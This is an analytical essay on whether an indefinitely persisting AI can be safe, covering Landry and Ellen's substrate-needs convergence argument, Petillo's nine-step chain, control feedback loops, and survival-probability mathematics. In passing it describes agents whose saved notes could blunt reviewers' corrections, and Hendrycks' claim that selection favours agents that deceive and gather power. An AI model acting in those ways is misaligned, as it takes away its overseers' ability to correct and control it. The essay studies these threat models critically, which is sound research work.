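# Can an AI system that goes on existing indefinitely be safe?

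## What the claim says, and what it means to persist and to be safe

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Most people in the field think its central problem is hard but solvable. A few writers argue that an AI of general ability that goes on existing and acting indefinitely cannot stay safe, however well its makers build it. In the strongest version of the claim, it is a contradiction for such a system to both persist and be safe.

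The argument comes mainly from Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, who has restated Landry's reasoning in terms that AI-safety researchers use. Their central claim, called substrate-needs convergence, is that selection among the parts of self-sufficient machinery favours whatever creates conditions that suit machines and kill organic life. Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* relates this claim to four usual requirements of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals fit human ones. People must have a reliable way to give a system goals and a way to choose those goals, the choice must suit humanity and not only the makers, and the safe systems must be the ones that people actually use. Petillo adds a fifth requirement: systems that start out safe must remain safe, at scale and over the long term. According to Landry's theory,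 there is no chance of this. Petillo takes no side and tries to show only that the argument is plausible, not that it is likely or proven.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws a related conclusion from the limits of software verification. The *Limits to Control Workshop*, held in Louisville in June 2025, listed him, Landry and the futurist Anders Sandberg as participants.

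### Four claims of different strength

Under the one heading of "impossible" these writers and their defenders make at least four claims.

1. No guarantee: nobody can certify that a persistent system will stay safe.
2. Eventual failure: the chance that the system has caused a catastrophe tends to one as time goes on.
3. Lethal development: the way such a system changes over time must, for reasons internal to it, turn it lethal.
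4. Contradiction: "this system persists" and "this system is safe" cannot both be true, as a matter of logic.

Yampolskiy's argument belongs with the no-guarantee claim. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into numbered premises, reconstructs it from an interview. He argues that permanent control of a superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine". It would require the most complex software ever written to start without bugs and stay that way for a hundred years or more, which nobody has achieved with any complex program. Formal verification can approach certainty but not reach it. A system that modifies itself can also store parts of its code in its environment, where proofs about the original program don't cover them. If a failure caused extinction, there would be no second try.

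The comparison with perpetual motion makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine, but no premise on the list is a law of that kind. The argument relies mainly on the track record of software and on the requirement of zero bugs, which is strict because most bugs don't kill anyone.

Ellen goes further and distinguishes two claims. The first is that no sound statistical guarantee could keep the long-run chance of human extinction below some acceptable percentage. The second is that this chance converges on certainty and that the trend is inevitable. This second claim combines eventual failure with lethal development, which are worth separating. A system might face the same small chance of a fatal accident every century, and so almost certainly fail in the end, even if its development had no particular direction.

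*On the Possibility of Impossibility of AGI Long Term Safety* states the lethal-development claim in general form, that two kinds of agent necessarily become misaligned to the extent that their metabolisms diverge. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of abilities people have.) *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, calls it "impossible in principle" to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life.

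The contradiction claim appears in the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. One reader imagined a superintelligence that cares about people, works out that it will not stay that way, and shuts itself down. A defender of the theory replied that this assumes a system that is aligned and remains aligned, and that this combination is the contradiction at issue. The same defender then called alignment "logically impossible (inherently contradictory)", but a few lines later asked people only to take very seriously the possibility that it is impossible, which is a much weaker claim.

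### Why the weaker claims do not yield a contradiction

If the contradiction claim is true, then no persistent system is safe, and any certificate that such a system is safe is false. None of the other three claims implies the contradiction claim.

A program can be safe even if nobody can show that it is, just as a statement in arithmetic can be true and have no proof. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues from computability theory that, for a broad class of programs that rewrite themselves, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after its next rewrite. He adds that this does not imply that such programs are unsafe.

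His result even depends on some programs being safe, because the theorem behind it covers only properties that some programs have and others lack. A question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case, and this can happen only if the answer varies. If the contradiction claim held for every self-modifying program, the answer to "will this one stay safe for ever?" would always be no, and a one-line program that printed "no" would always be right.

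An AI system's eventual failure can have probability one without permanent safety being logically impossible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, tails will eventually come up with probability one, but an endless run of heads involves no contradiction. The chance of catastrophe may also tend to one over unlimited time and still be tiny over the next hundred years. Whether it tends to one depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in one period given that none has happened before, and on how that rate changes over time.

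In the lethal-development claim, "must" means required by the laws of nature. A stone that nobody holds up must fall in this sense, since hovering would break the laws of physics but not those of logic. A defender can fairly reply that the contradiction does follow if the laws are included among the premises, because the laws, a description of the machinery and the statement that it stays safe cannot all be true. Ellen describes the method in roughly these terms, and the case against perpetual motion has the same form. But the conclusion is then only as secure as the least certain empirical premise, and "logically impossible" implies more certainty than that. The claim also needs to specify a rate, because machinery that must turn lethal at some point might take ten thousand years to do so.

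### Agents, memory and self-modification

Among today's systems, language-model agents come closest to what these claims describe. A language model is a large neural network trained to continue text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine how it does so. By itself, a model turns one stretch of text into another and stops. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program, often called a scaffold, that runs in a loop. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model writes the next action. The scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is finished, or when it reaches a limit on time or money.

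A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it usually retains nothing after a session ends, so any memory between sessions has to be stored outside the weights. The agent writes notes to a file or a database. At the start of the next session, the scaffold loads the notes, or searches them for whatever seems relevant, and gives them to the model along with the new task. For example, a coding agent might spend Monday discovering that a test fails only with an old version of some library, and write that down. On Tuesday, a fresh run of the same model reads the note and starts from there. The weights have not changed. The discovery is stored in a text file, which a person can read, correct or delete.

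Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own weights, code, memory or hardware that alters its later behaviour. Even a note that an agent saves to its memory counts if it changes what the agent does later. If its developer permits it, an agent can go further and rewrite its standing instructions or the code of its scaffold. The developer usually starts the training runs that produce new weights, even where agents do much of the work, and people still run the industry that makes the chips.

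*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modifying agents more narrowly, as those that can alter the components "governing their own future learning and decision-making". A note telling later sessions to disregard a certain reviewer's corrections would alter those components, but a note about a library hardly would. The paper criticizes auditors for examining the current policy, or how the agent acts now, when long-run safety depends on the learner that will produce later policies. An agent might keep complying outwardly while corrections gradually have less effect on what it will do next.

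It is unclear what counts as part of the system. We can describe the coding agent as a fixed program that reads its own notes as input, or as a program that changes every time it writes a note. No fact about the machine determines which description is right. Yampolskiy's worry about code stored out in the world concerns this boundary, because a check that covers the weights but not the notes misses part of what determines the agent's behaviour.

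### What may persist, and what "safe" may mean

"The system persists" can mean several things, and one can easily be true without the others. A single process may run without interruption. Stored weights and their memory may persist while sitting inactive between uses. A set of goals may outlast all the software that pursued it. Goals may also disappear from a process that never stops, through goal drift, which is a gradual, unintended change in what the system in effect pursues.

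The persisting thing may instead be a line of successors, each version producing or giving way to the next. Gumbau Mezquita formalises this sense by representing the system at time $t$ by the number $x_t$ of a program, and self-modification by a rule $\Phi$ with $x_{t+1} = \Phi(x_t)$. The individual programs do not change, only which one is running, and "the system" is the whole sequence together with the rule. In this model the code may keep changing for ever while the behaviour stays exactly the same, a condition he calls semantic stasis.

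Landry and Ellen mean a much larger system, one that maintains and replaces its own parts, including hardware, without human help. It would in effect be a machine economy with its own mines, chemical plants and chip factories. They also include every later version of it.

"Safe" also has several senses. Landry and Ellen use "catastrophe" to mean the death of all humans, so a safe system may still make plenty of mistakes. In the strictest sense, "safe" means that no catastrophe ever happens. A weaker sense is a guarantee for a stated period, meaning a justified upper limit on the chance of catastrophe over, say, a century. Ellen's usage falls between these two, since he uses "long term" to mean infinite time in theory and decades to centuries in practice. A still weaker sense is "safe until someone stops it", which requires that the system do no catastrophic harm before people shut it down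 and that the means of shutting it down work. This sense depends heavily on corrigibility, the disposition to accept shutdown and correction and to keep the means of both in working order.

| What persists | No catastrophe, ever | Chance capped for a century | Safe until someone stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running process | Possible for a simple device, open for a general agent | Possible, and easier if its behaviour stays fixed | Possible while people control the power |
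| Stored weights with memory | Yes while nobody runs them, open in use | Depends on who runs them and for what | Possible if people can reach every copy |
| A set of goals | Depends on the goals | Depends on the goals and on drift | Only if the goals leave room for shutdown |
| A line of successors | Open | Open, and each version needs fresh evidence | Possible while people approve each version |
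| A self-sufficient machine economy | No, according to Landry and Ellen | No such cap, according to Landry and Ellen | Doubtful, since it needs nothing that people supply |

The right-hand column is more legitimate than it looks, because a system with no set end can still come to an end. If people can stop it whenever they choose, and do so in time, it has persisted in the sense defined here and has also been safe. The proponents make their case in the bottom row, and a result there needs further argument before it applies to the rows above.

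### What a contradiction would need

In its bare form, the claim is that nothing can both persist indefinitely and be safe. A thermostat is a counterexample. It reads a temperature and switches a boiler on or off, with no set end. When it wears out, the owner can replace it with an identical one, so even the line of successors can continue indefinitely. A thermostat is also safe, in that it will not exterminate humanity.

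Landry and Ellen would answer, reasonably, that they never meant thermostats. But then persistence is not what conflicts with safety. Any conflict has to come from whatever separates their machinery from the thing on the wall, and their argument and Gumbau Mezquita's point to three differences:

- Generality. The system acts in so many domains that nobody can list its effects in advance, whereas a thermostat has two outputs. Evidence bears on this if it shows whether people can keep a capable system's actions within known limits.
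- Self-modification. The system that acts next year is not the one that people tested. What matters here is whether any safe property can survive an unlimited series of changes, and what happens to real agents that change while they run.
- Self-sufficiency. Once machinery makes its own parts, people lose the hold that comes from supplying its power, chips and labour. The open matter is whether selection among the parts would then overrun every control.

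Present agents have a good deal of the first property, some of the second and none of the third.

These premises are easy to overlook because writers include them in the meaning of "general". Gumbau Mezquita includes open-ended self-modification, so a system whose behaviour has stopped changing counts as narrow by definition. Ellen includes self-sufficiency. Someone who just means a system that can do many kinds of task doesn't have to accept either premise, because a model with frozen weights on a company's servers can translate, write code and plan a journey without altering itself or making its own hardware. "General AI cannot be certified safe" and "general AI will kill everyone" therefore differ in strength and are also about different kinds of machine.

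The three properties together do not produce a contradiction either. One can consistently describe a general, self-modifying and self-sufficient system that always keeps its effects within the range that people can survive. The argument needs a premise about control to rule out such a system, and Petillo's summary supplies one as its fifth step: a superintelligence would need more control to preserve its goals against evolutionary pressure than is available to any system of any type. He does not prove that step in his post. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the theory agreed with other readers that this step was the main crux.

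## The argument that self-sufficient machines would evolve towards harming life

The case for that fifth step starts from an unusual definition of AI. Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023), a forum post, treats a general AI as a population of connected parts, including chips, cables, robots, power plants and the code that runs on them. By this definition, a company or an economy that automated its whole chain of production and no longer needed people to maintain its machinery would be a general AI.

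Machinery that runs without human help has to make its own replacement parts, because parts don't last. It also changes its code by learning, and it redesigns its hardware. After fifty years, the machines are a different population from the one people first built.

Two processes act on this population. One is control, by which the machinery adjusts its own effects to keep them within limits that people can survive. The other is natural selection among the parts. Landry and Ellen claim that selection must push the effects beyond those limits despite the control.

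### Control as a loop of five steps

Ellen argues that any method of control has to work as a feedback loop, and he divides the loop into five steps.

1. Detect: sensors pick up the state of the surroundings and of the hardware itself.
2. Model: the machinery builds a description of its environment from those readings.
3. Simulate: it works out how effects would spread through the modelled environment.
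4. Compare: it checks the predicted effects against reference values for human safety.
5. Correct: it acts to bring the effects back into line, and then detects again.

If the machinery started washing its silicon wafers with a new solvent, sensors at the plant might measure the solvent but not what it turns into fifty kilometres downstream. Even with perfect readings, the machinery's model of the river would leave things out, because the machinery is simpler than the world it has to describe. The machinery also can't model code that it has not yet learned. Many physical systems are chaotic, so a tiny error in a simulation's starting values grows until the forecast is worthless. To compare outcomes, the machinery needs a common scale for harm to fish, farmland and kidneys, and any such scale rests on disputed values. By the time the machinery acts, the solvent may have reached groundwater,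 where no valve can control it.

*The Control Problem* lists limits of this sort for every step, mostly as questions for academics, such as how much information sensors lose to noise and whether a simulation can run as fast as the effects it simulates. Ellen thinks dozens of published impossibility results seem to apply, but he does not derive a limit on control from any of them.

Ellen claims that the losses multiply from step to step. If each step handled 99% of the effects that matter to human survival, the whole loop would handle about 95%, since $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$. But the loop repeats, and a second pass could catch most of what the first one missed. If the misses were independent, only about 0.24% of harmful effects would get past both passes. So multiplication alone doesn't produce growing losses. The loop would also have to keep missing the same kinds of effect, which Ellen expects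 because of selection.

### How selection among the parts would work

Some uncontrolled effects will happen to help the parts that caused them. For example, two versions of a maintenance routine might differ only in how readily they declare a component worn out. The version that does so more readily causes more orders for new components, and it spreads because the new components arrive with that version installed. Nobody planned this, and the machinery need not represent it as a goal.

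AI-safety researchers more often discuss instrumental convergence, the tendency of a planner with almost any goal to seek things like computing power because they help it achieve that goal. Substrate-needs convergence would result from which parts happen to last and multiply, rather than from planning, so giving the planner better goals would not remove the pressure.

Correction could make matters worse in one respect. It removes variants whose harmful effects it can detect, which leaves more room for variants whose harmful effects it can't, much as antibiotics leave more room for resistant bacteria. If this is right, the misses are not independent, because selection concentrates them among the effects that the correction loop can't detect.

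Ellen compares the process to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that takes away an infected rat's fear of cat urine. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite moves to its next host. A few parasitic cells can therefore redirect a far more capable animal. Ellen notes that, unlike the parasite, a variant that helps the machinery grow benefits its host. The safety controls hold the machinery back, so he expects selection to remove them.

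None of this would hurt people if machines needed the same conditions as people. Ellen's example of the difference is chip production, which requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, whereas finished chips compute best in extreme cold. Human tissue burns at the first and freezes at the second. (He attributes the figure to silicon dioxide, but it fits pure silicon, which melts at about 1,414 °C.)

This example is weak evidence of a conflict over the whole planet. People already melt silicon in furnaces, inside buildings where people work. Ellen partly concedes this. He calls temperature and pressure misleading, because machinery can measure and control them locally, and bases his argument on innumerable other conditions that no built-in control could cover. In later replies he mentions low oxygen, little water and toxic chemicals. Oxygen and water are better examples than heat because both corrode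 metal, so machinery would last longer in air with less of them.

Landry describes the difference as one of metabolism. In the discussion of *On the Possibility of Impossibility of AGI Long Term Safety*, this covers how each kind of being gets energy from the environment and which "alphabet" of atoms it builds with. His dialogue *No People as Pets* argues that external alignment, which is mainly economic, must therefore fail in the long term. A chip factory today depends on workers, suppliers and customers, so it has to avoid poisoning too many of them. Self-sufficient machinery would have nothing to buy from people. Ellen expects electric motors to outperform muscle, and code to copy itself faster than people can teach one another. A factory can reproduce components in days to months, while people take decades to raise a new adult. Once trade no longer restrains the machinery, only its internal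 control loop is left to do so.

### Effects that nobody can contain, and a trend towards extinction

Ellen concludes that no one can guarantee a limit on the risk and that extinction becomes certain. These two conclusions rely on different amounts of this reasoning.

The first, which Ellen calls uncontainability, depends only on the limits on the control loop. He thinks it is reason enough, as a precaution, never to build such machinery, because far more changes would break the conditions people depend on than would sustain them. That judgement doesn't depend on any claim about evolution. Ellen says the other impossibility arguments he knows of, including one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, were all about uncontainability.

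The argument for convergence on human extinction also depends on selection and on a conflict between what the machines need and what people need. Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023) argues briefly that control cannot constrain most of the machinery's effects, that some of those effects feed back into maintaining or replicating the hardware that caused them, and that what the hardware needs is toxic to people. Landry's own notes state that if AGI comes to exist and continues to exist, changes lethal to the whole human species will eventually follow.

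The argument therefore requires that the machinery's internal feedback loop be too narrow to prevent lethal outcomes and that the external loop of selection be broad enough to reach them. Proving that the internal loop is limited does not show where the external loop leads.

### Petillo's nine steps

Petillo laid out the whole chain in 2024 so that critics could say which link they reject. In paraphrase, the steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* are these:

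1. Every system, even a superintelligence, can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and influence its surroundings only incompletely.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects it cannot foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some subsystems will come to favour growth more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours those subsystems over the ones that serve the original goals.
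5. To protect the original goals from this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
6. Goals that don't serve the subsystems' own needs gradually give way to goals that do.
7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life need incompatible conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines outcompete living things.
9. The machinery expands and destroys biological life as a side effect, whatever values it began with.

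Few people would deny that even a superintelligence fails to foresee some of its effects. Step 3 is also easy to accept if it means only that unwanted variants sometimes appear. Petillo compares these variants to cancer cells, most of which the immune system kills, though some survive and kill the host. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would suppress its variants better than a body does, because it is intelligent, or worse, because it is so large and complex.

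Petillo is less cautious about the end of the chain. He argues that selection acts on every part all the time, so sceptics have to explain what would keep any part of the biosphere off limits indefinitely. In his view, it isn't enough to say that the machinery would stop growing because the last pockets of life would hardly be worth consuming. His demand is fair if step 5 holds, but if the machinery can keep its goals, a rule against entering the Amazon would be explanation enough.

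Step 5 remains the crux: without it the conclusion fails, as Petillo himself agreed in reply to a critic.

He supports it with an intuition about prediction rather than a proof. Some systems are like a gas in a box, where the random movements of molecules average out and the pressure is easy to calculate. Others are like three bodies orbiting one another, where even the smallest measurement error grows exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, no model will be detailed enough for a superintelligence to control the results of its actions.

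But a system can be unpredictable and still controllable. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit under the pull of the Sun and the Earth. Nobody could calculate its path years ahead from one set of measurements, but its operators keep it in place with small thruster burns every few weeks. In the same discussion, a defender of the theory argued that in engineering generally, a controller must first know which factors are relevant, and that extra modelling cannot reveal what has been left out. This may answer the objection, because the telescope's operators know which few numbers matter, whereas it might not be clear which of a machine economy's thousands of effects on soil or air mattered until the damage was well advanced.

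Ellen defends step 5 by arguing that control works only through signals, and the machinery can send, receive and process a limited number of them. But selection works through every physical effect that passes between the parts and their surroundings, which is a far larger set. He calls this a "fundamental inequality" and concludes that the system, however intelligent, can intervene on only a tiny portion of the feedback that selects its own parts.

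The difference in size doesn't settle the matter, because a household thermostat holds the temperature while leaving almost everything else about the air uncontrolled, including the path of every molecule. It would be enough to control the effects that would kill people, or the effects that selection depends on. An effect matters to selection only if it changes how often some part survives or gets copied. If the machinery copies parts in only a few factories, from blueprints that each factory verifies, control at those factories could make up for a great deal of ignorance elsewhere.

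Ellen would presumably answer that the factories and the checks are also made of parts, and that selection works on them too. That may be true, but step 5 then depends on how often the checks fail and whether the failures push in one direction, which are questions about particular designs.

When readers doubted the inequality, Ellen asked them to show first that the forces of selection are simple enough for the machinery to model. He told another reader that anyone who claims people can engineer extinction risk away bears the burden of proof. That is a reasonable policy for companies that want to build such machinery, but it doesn't support a claim of impossibility, because whoever makes that claim has to show that no design could work.

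### The estimate of under 500 years

A footnote in *The Control Problem* gives Landry's estimate that selection among the parts of self-sufficient machinery would need less than 500 years to cause extinction across the ecosystem. Organic life took about 3.7 billion years to get from its origin to a species that causes a mass extinction, so the figure needs some explaining. Ellen offers four reasons:

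- Machinery can repurpose functions and infrastructure that already exist, whereas the first organisms started from scratch.
- Standard hardware lets code spread with very little movement of matter, much as ideas spread faster than genes.
- Hardware reproduces in days to months, against decades for people.
- The conditions that machinery needs are much further from the Earth's present state than the conditions that living things need, so it would change the planet more.

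Ellen does not calculate a number from these reasons in the footnote. A calculation would need at least a rate of variation, a strength of selection and some measure of how far the environment must change before people die, and the footnote gives none of these. The first three reasons make it plausible that machines would evolve faster than animals, but they don't establish how many times faster. The fourth may even be a reason to expect a longer period, because a bigger change to the planet takes more work.

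The estimate also starts only when self-sufficient machinery exists, so it is not a forecast of when people would be at risk.

### Could a designed system suppress selection?

Natural selection requires that the members of a population vary, that copies inherit the variations, and that the variations affect how many copies there are. Organisms could not choose whether to meet these requirements, but a designer of machines might be able to remove one, for instance by having factories build every part from a protected master copy and by giving no part any influence over how many of its kind they build. Digital error correction can also make copying mistakes extremely rare.

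Petillo and Ellen reply that copying mistakes are only one source of variation. The machinery also learns new code from its inputs, assembles hardware in new configurations and connects old parts in new ways. Even a perfectly copied part can do something new when it is connected to different parts. Designers can't simply forbid these changes, because machinery that stopped adapting would not stay self-sufficient in a changing world.

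That is a good argument that variation will persist, but a weaker one that the variations will be inherited. If a part does something new only because of its neighbours, copying the part doesn't copy the new behaviour unless the arrangement is copied too, and selection can't build on behaviour that isn't inherited. Learned code is the more serious case, because machines would benefit from copying what they have learned to each other.

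An older objection is that evolution is slow and blind, so deliberate engineering would outpace it. Ellen traces this objection to Yudkowsky's essays on evolution, and thinks Yudkowsky wrongly treats evolution as a search from scratch through single mutations, when it often takes over existing functions for new uses. Ellen also thinks Yudkowsky overlooks how fast code can spread, and how closely learning and selection would interact in a machine that does both. These points weaken the claim that engineering must outpace evolution, but they don't rule out that it could.

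Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, starts from the same requirements in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* but reaches a weaker conclusion. He applies them to AI agents that companies and armies choose among. An organisation that hands more decisions to AI may gain on its rivals, and the agents that spread this way may be those that replace people, deceive others and gather power. Hendrycks concludes that the most successful agents will probably have undesirable traits and that humanity could lose control of its future. To counter this, he proposes careful design of agents' motivations, limits on what they may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

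His argument does not depend on self-sufficient machinery or a conflict between silicon and carbon, and it applies to the kind of competition that already exists between firms. Ellen considers it incomplete because it covers only agents. He wants to include the physical parts, how these take on new functions, and any needs that no agent represents as a goal. A critic took nearly the opposite view, arguing that evolutionary reasoning cannot justify 99% confidence in disaster if people can arrange incentives so that benign systems spread best, especially since respected scientists from Malthus onwards have got such reasoning wrong.

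### Leaving Earth, coexistence and restraint

One reader of *The Control Problem* accepted that machines' physical needs create real pressure but doubted that it must outweigh every opposing pressure. He pointed out that the machines could use the rest of the solar system.

Ellen replied that a population doesn't make decisions, so this was like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Even if some machines left, she argued, the groups that didn't spend resources on the journey would stay behind and multiply. The comparison assumes that the machines have no way to decide collectively, and Ellen does say that the whole population would have none. But a civilisation of superintelligent machines, unlike rabbits, might have a government. Whether that government could enforce a decision to leave is the same question disputed under step 5.

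The same reader suggested symbiosis, which evolution has produced many times. Ellen answered that the partners in those cases were all organic and had something to exchange, whereas self-sufficient machinery would gain nothing from people. The machinery might also rebuild itself from materials more like our own. In a reply under *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen wrote that a system built like living cells at many levels would no longer be artificial and would not have the general capacities that people imagine. If its parts were still standardised, the argument would still apply. The first half of this reply protects the theory by definition, and leaves open that an advanced machine civilisation could become compatible with life, whether or not it is still called artificial.

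The reader's best-known example was India's sacred cows. Most Hindus don't eat cattle, although they could and beef is nutritious, and this restraint has lasted for many generations. An AI civilisation might have a similar culture towards the biosphere. Ellen objected that cows and people are both mammals with nearly the same needs, that they benefit from each other, and that some people in India slaughter or export cattle anyway. He added that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, while human evolution spans millions of years.

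That last reply fits badly with a process that is supposed to finish within 500 years, but generations may be a better measure than years. Four thousand years is 160 human generations of 25 years each. Machinery that replaced its parts every month would go through 160 generations in just over 13 years. Restraint that outlasts human dynasties may therefore be weak evidence about restraint among machines.

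Ellen's other, stronger point is that machine restraint would have to be close to universal, because one group that broke the rule could keep growing until it took over. Human societies police people who break their rules, and the reader proposed a comparable protection for machines, with massively redundant safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen accepts that redundancy works in aircraft software, where engineers know what to protect and the code doesn't change. He doubts that it works for machinery whose functions keep changing in ways its original safeguards weren't designed to handle.

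### Infinite time and small errors

A reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* supposed that the proofs were probably correct but relied on infinite time, in which everything possible happens. He wrote that the process would matter on a human timescale only if the superintelligence were incompetent, since it could have spent more effort on monitoring itself. Petillo answered that the arguments he was summarising do not assume infinite time, or periods too long to matter. He agreed that the system would fall short, but only because no system could do the task. The argument therefore still depends on step 5, and Landry's estimate is the only support for a period of centuries.

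Another reader granted that some errors are inevitable but denied that they must build up. People run very complicated systems with very low failure rates. They keep spare capacity, avoid working at their limits, and install backups, so that small errors cancel out. A more intelligent controller should do this better. A critic elsewhere cited semiconductor factories, where failures don't build up to the point of killing everyone at the plant.

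Ellen's reply about the factories is one of his better ones. He says people and automatic systems do correct errors there, but the factory also depends on a large part of the human economy. A factory that did too much harm could not keep running, because its workers would quit and its suppliers would fail. A self-sufficient system has no such outside limit. He accepts that errors can be corrected with high confidence at the level of bits, but asks whether the same is true of a large neural network, or of an entire automated economy whose code and hardware keep changing.

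He also says the objection succeeds only if nothing selects for errors that make the machinery more dangerous to people, or if the machinery can detect and correct such errors completely and quickly enough. This test is useful, but "completely" is too strict, because the machinery would only have to keep the damage below the level that kills people.

A defender of substrate-needs convergence cited Boeing, one of whose aircraft lost a door panel in flight in January 2024. The company and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this, and two earlier crashes of the same type of aircraft had given them more reason than ever to take care, but a few missed details still combined into a failure. The case is incomplete evidence for the theory. Regulators grounded the affected aircraft and had them inspected, and the error did not spread because faulty panels bring no advantage in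 aviation. Harmful errors in self-sufficient machines would have to help the parts that produced them to multiply. The defender also argued that a system that keeps learning never runs out of new unknown factors, which explains why errors would continue but not why they would accumulate.

### The status of the proof

Ellen writes in *The Control Problem* that he includes no formal reasoning, partly to keep the post brief, but he and Landry maintain that it exists. The host of The Jim Rutt Show remarks in *Transcript of EP 181* that Landry has written extensively on AI risk. Much of this writing consists of short indented lines that break each claim into pieces, a layout Ellen defends as a format for analysis.

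Critics have objected more to the argument's vocabulary than to its layout. One complained that Landry uses words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in senses of his own, which a reader could learn only from his 517-page book on metaphysics. This critic held that it is the author's job to state a result in a clear, standard form, because otherwise nobody can tell a deep argument from an empty one. Ellen replied that he had never claimed to have a mathematical proof. He said that he and Landry now wrote "formal reasoning" instead of "proof", and that other fields, such as software verification, also use formal notation that isn't ordinary mathematics. He thought critics had dismissed the conclusion without working through the premises.

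Both sides have a point, but the critics' matters more here. An argument in unfamiliar notation may still be correct, but readers cannot rely on it until somebody else has checked it. People trust software verification because others can run the checks.

Ellen has conceded most of this in practice. In late 2024 he invited volunteers to help turn the reasoning into mathematics through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research problems. According to the project's description, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Landry had formalised his reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and precise analytical language that is not accessible to other researchers. No theorem in mathematical notation had yet proved uncontainability from sound empirical premises.

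The project builds on a toy model suggested by Sandberg. The model represents the AI as a function that turns strings of ones and zeros into other strings. Two numbers describe the function. One is the size of the circuit needed to compute it, and the other is how "hashy" it is, or how thoroughly it mixes its input. A very hashy function gives a completely different output when a single digit of the input changes. A second function represents the alignment system, which has to find a test that keeps the first one producing acceptable outputs. If the AI function scrambles its input completely, such a test may need more resources than are available.

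The approach at least defines "control needed" and "control possible" as quantities that somebody could calculate. How well it applies to real machinery depends on how closely that machinery resembles a hash function. Engineers usually try to build machines that, unlike hash functions, have parts they can test separately and respond to small changes with small effects, though large neural networks are harder to describe that way.

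The team worked from January to April 2025. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* describes the result as "a first, exploratory step" towards understanding which parameters matter for controlling an agent, and how fast the resources needed for control grow with them. The work left open whether this growth is linear, exponential or abrupt. Step 5 requires the growth to be fast, since control might keep up if it were slow enough.

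Most of the people known to have examined the reasoning closely are collaborators. Ellen says he probed Landry's argument for a year and a half and found the premises sound and the logic consistent. Sandberg, the project's listed research lead, needed eight hours of conversation to grasp the model of uncontainability. The project description also mentions an unnamed mathematician from outside AI safety who was to begin independent work that December. The camp's account reports no finished theorem and no outside check of Landry's derivation, and it is unclear whether anyone outside has checked it since. The project's plan covered only uncontainability and left convergence on extinction for later work.

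## When small risks add up to certain failure, and when they do not

The claim that extinction is eventually certain is partly about probability, and we can examine that part without knowing anything about machine economies.

Let $p_t$ be the hazard rate in year $t$. The chance of getting through the first year is $1-p_1$, and the chance of getting through $T$ years is

$$S_T = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_T).$$

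Each $p_t$ already assumes that the earlier years went well, so the formula holds whether or not the years are independent of each other.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, used this product to ask what anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation, would need to last for ever. If the yearly risk never changes, the chance of lasting for ever is exactly zero, however small the risk. But Eubanks found "no mathematical objection" to indefinite survival if the risk keeps falling fast enough.

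As long as no single $p_t$ equals one, the hazards shrink "fast enough" exactly when they add up to a finite total. The chance of never failing is then above zero; otherwise it is zero.

- Suppose the total is infinite. Since $1-p$ is never more than $e^{-p}$, the chance $S_T$ is at most $e^{-(p_1+\cdots+p_T)}$, which shrinks to zero as the sum in the exponent grows.
- Suppose the total is finite. Then from some year onwards the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of failing at any time after that year is no more than their sum, so the system has a better than even chance of lasting for ever once it gets there. Only a finite number of years come before, and it has some chance of surviving each of them.

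The table gives the chance of no catastrophe under three different hazards.

| Hazard in year $t$ | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After a million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, every year | 90% | 37% | practically zero | 0 |
| 1% divided by $t$ | 95% | 93% | 87% | 0 |
| 1% divided by $t^2$ | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If the hazard in year $t$ is 1% divided by $t^2$, the hazards for all time add up to only about 1.6%. If it is 1% divided by $t$, they add up to infinity, but so slowly that the chance of survival takes about $10^{30}$ years to fall to one half. A system with this second hazard would have a 79% chance of lasting $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years, roughly the age of the universe. It is still certain to fail eventually, just as the system with a constant 0.1% hazard is.

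A system that has a chance of lasting for ever can still be very dangerous early on. If its hazard in year $t$ is 50% divided by $t^2$, the total hazard is finite and the system has a 36% chance of never failing, but it also has a 50% chance of killing everyone in the first year. Anyone who cared about the next century, or the next billion years, should prefer a system whose hazard is 1% divided by $t$, even though that system is certain to fail eventually.

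So knowing that failure is "certain in the end" may not help us judge the risk over any period that people care about. A proof about infinite time would not apply to the decades or centuries that Ellen also has in mind. A claim about centuries depends on the size of the hazard. For extinction to be 99% likely within Landry's 500 years, for example, the hazard would have to average about 0.9% a year.

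### What could make the hazard fall or rise

Eubanks works through a case in which the risk does fall fast enough. Someone keeps a file on a hard drive that has an even chance of failing each year, adds another such drive every year, and rebuilds any that fail. The file is lost only if all the drives fail in the same year, and its chance of lasting for ever is about 29%. This holds only if the drives fail independently. If there is any constant chance of an event that destroys all of them at once, such as a comet hitting the planet, the file's chance of lasting for ever is zero.

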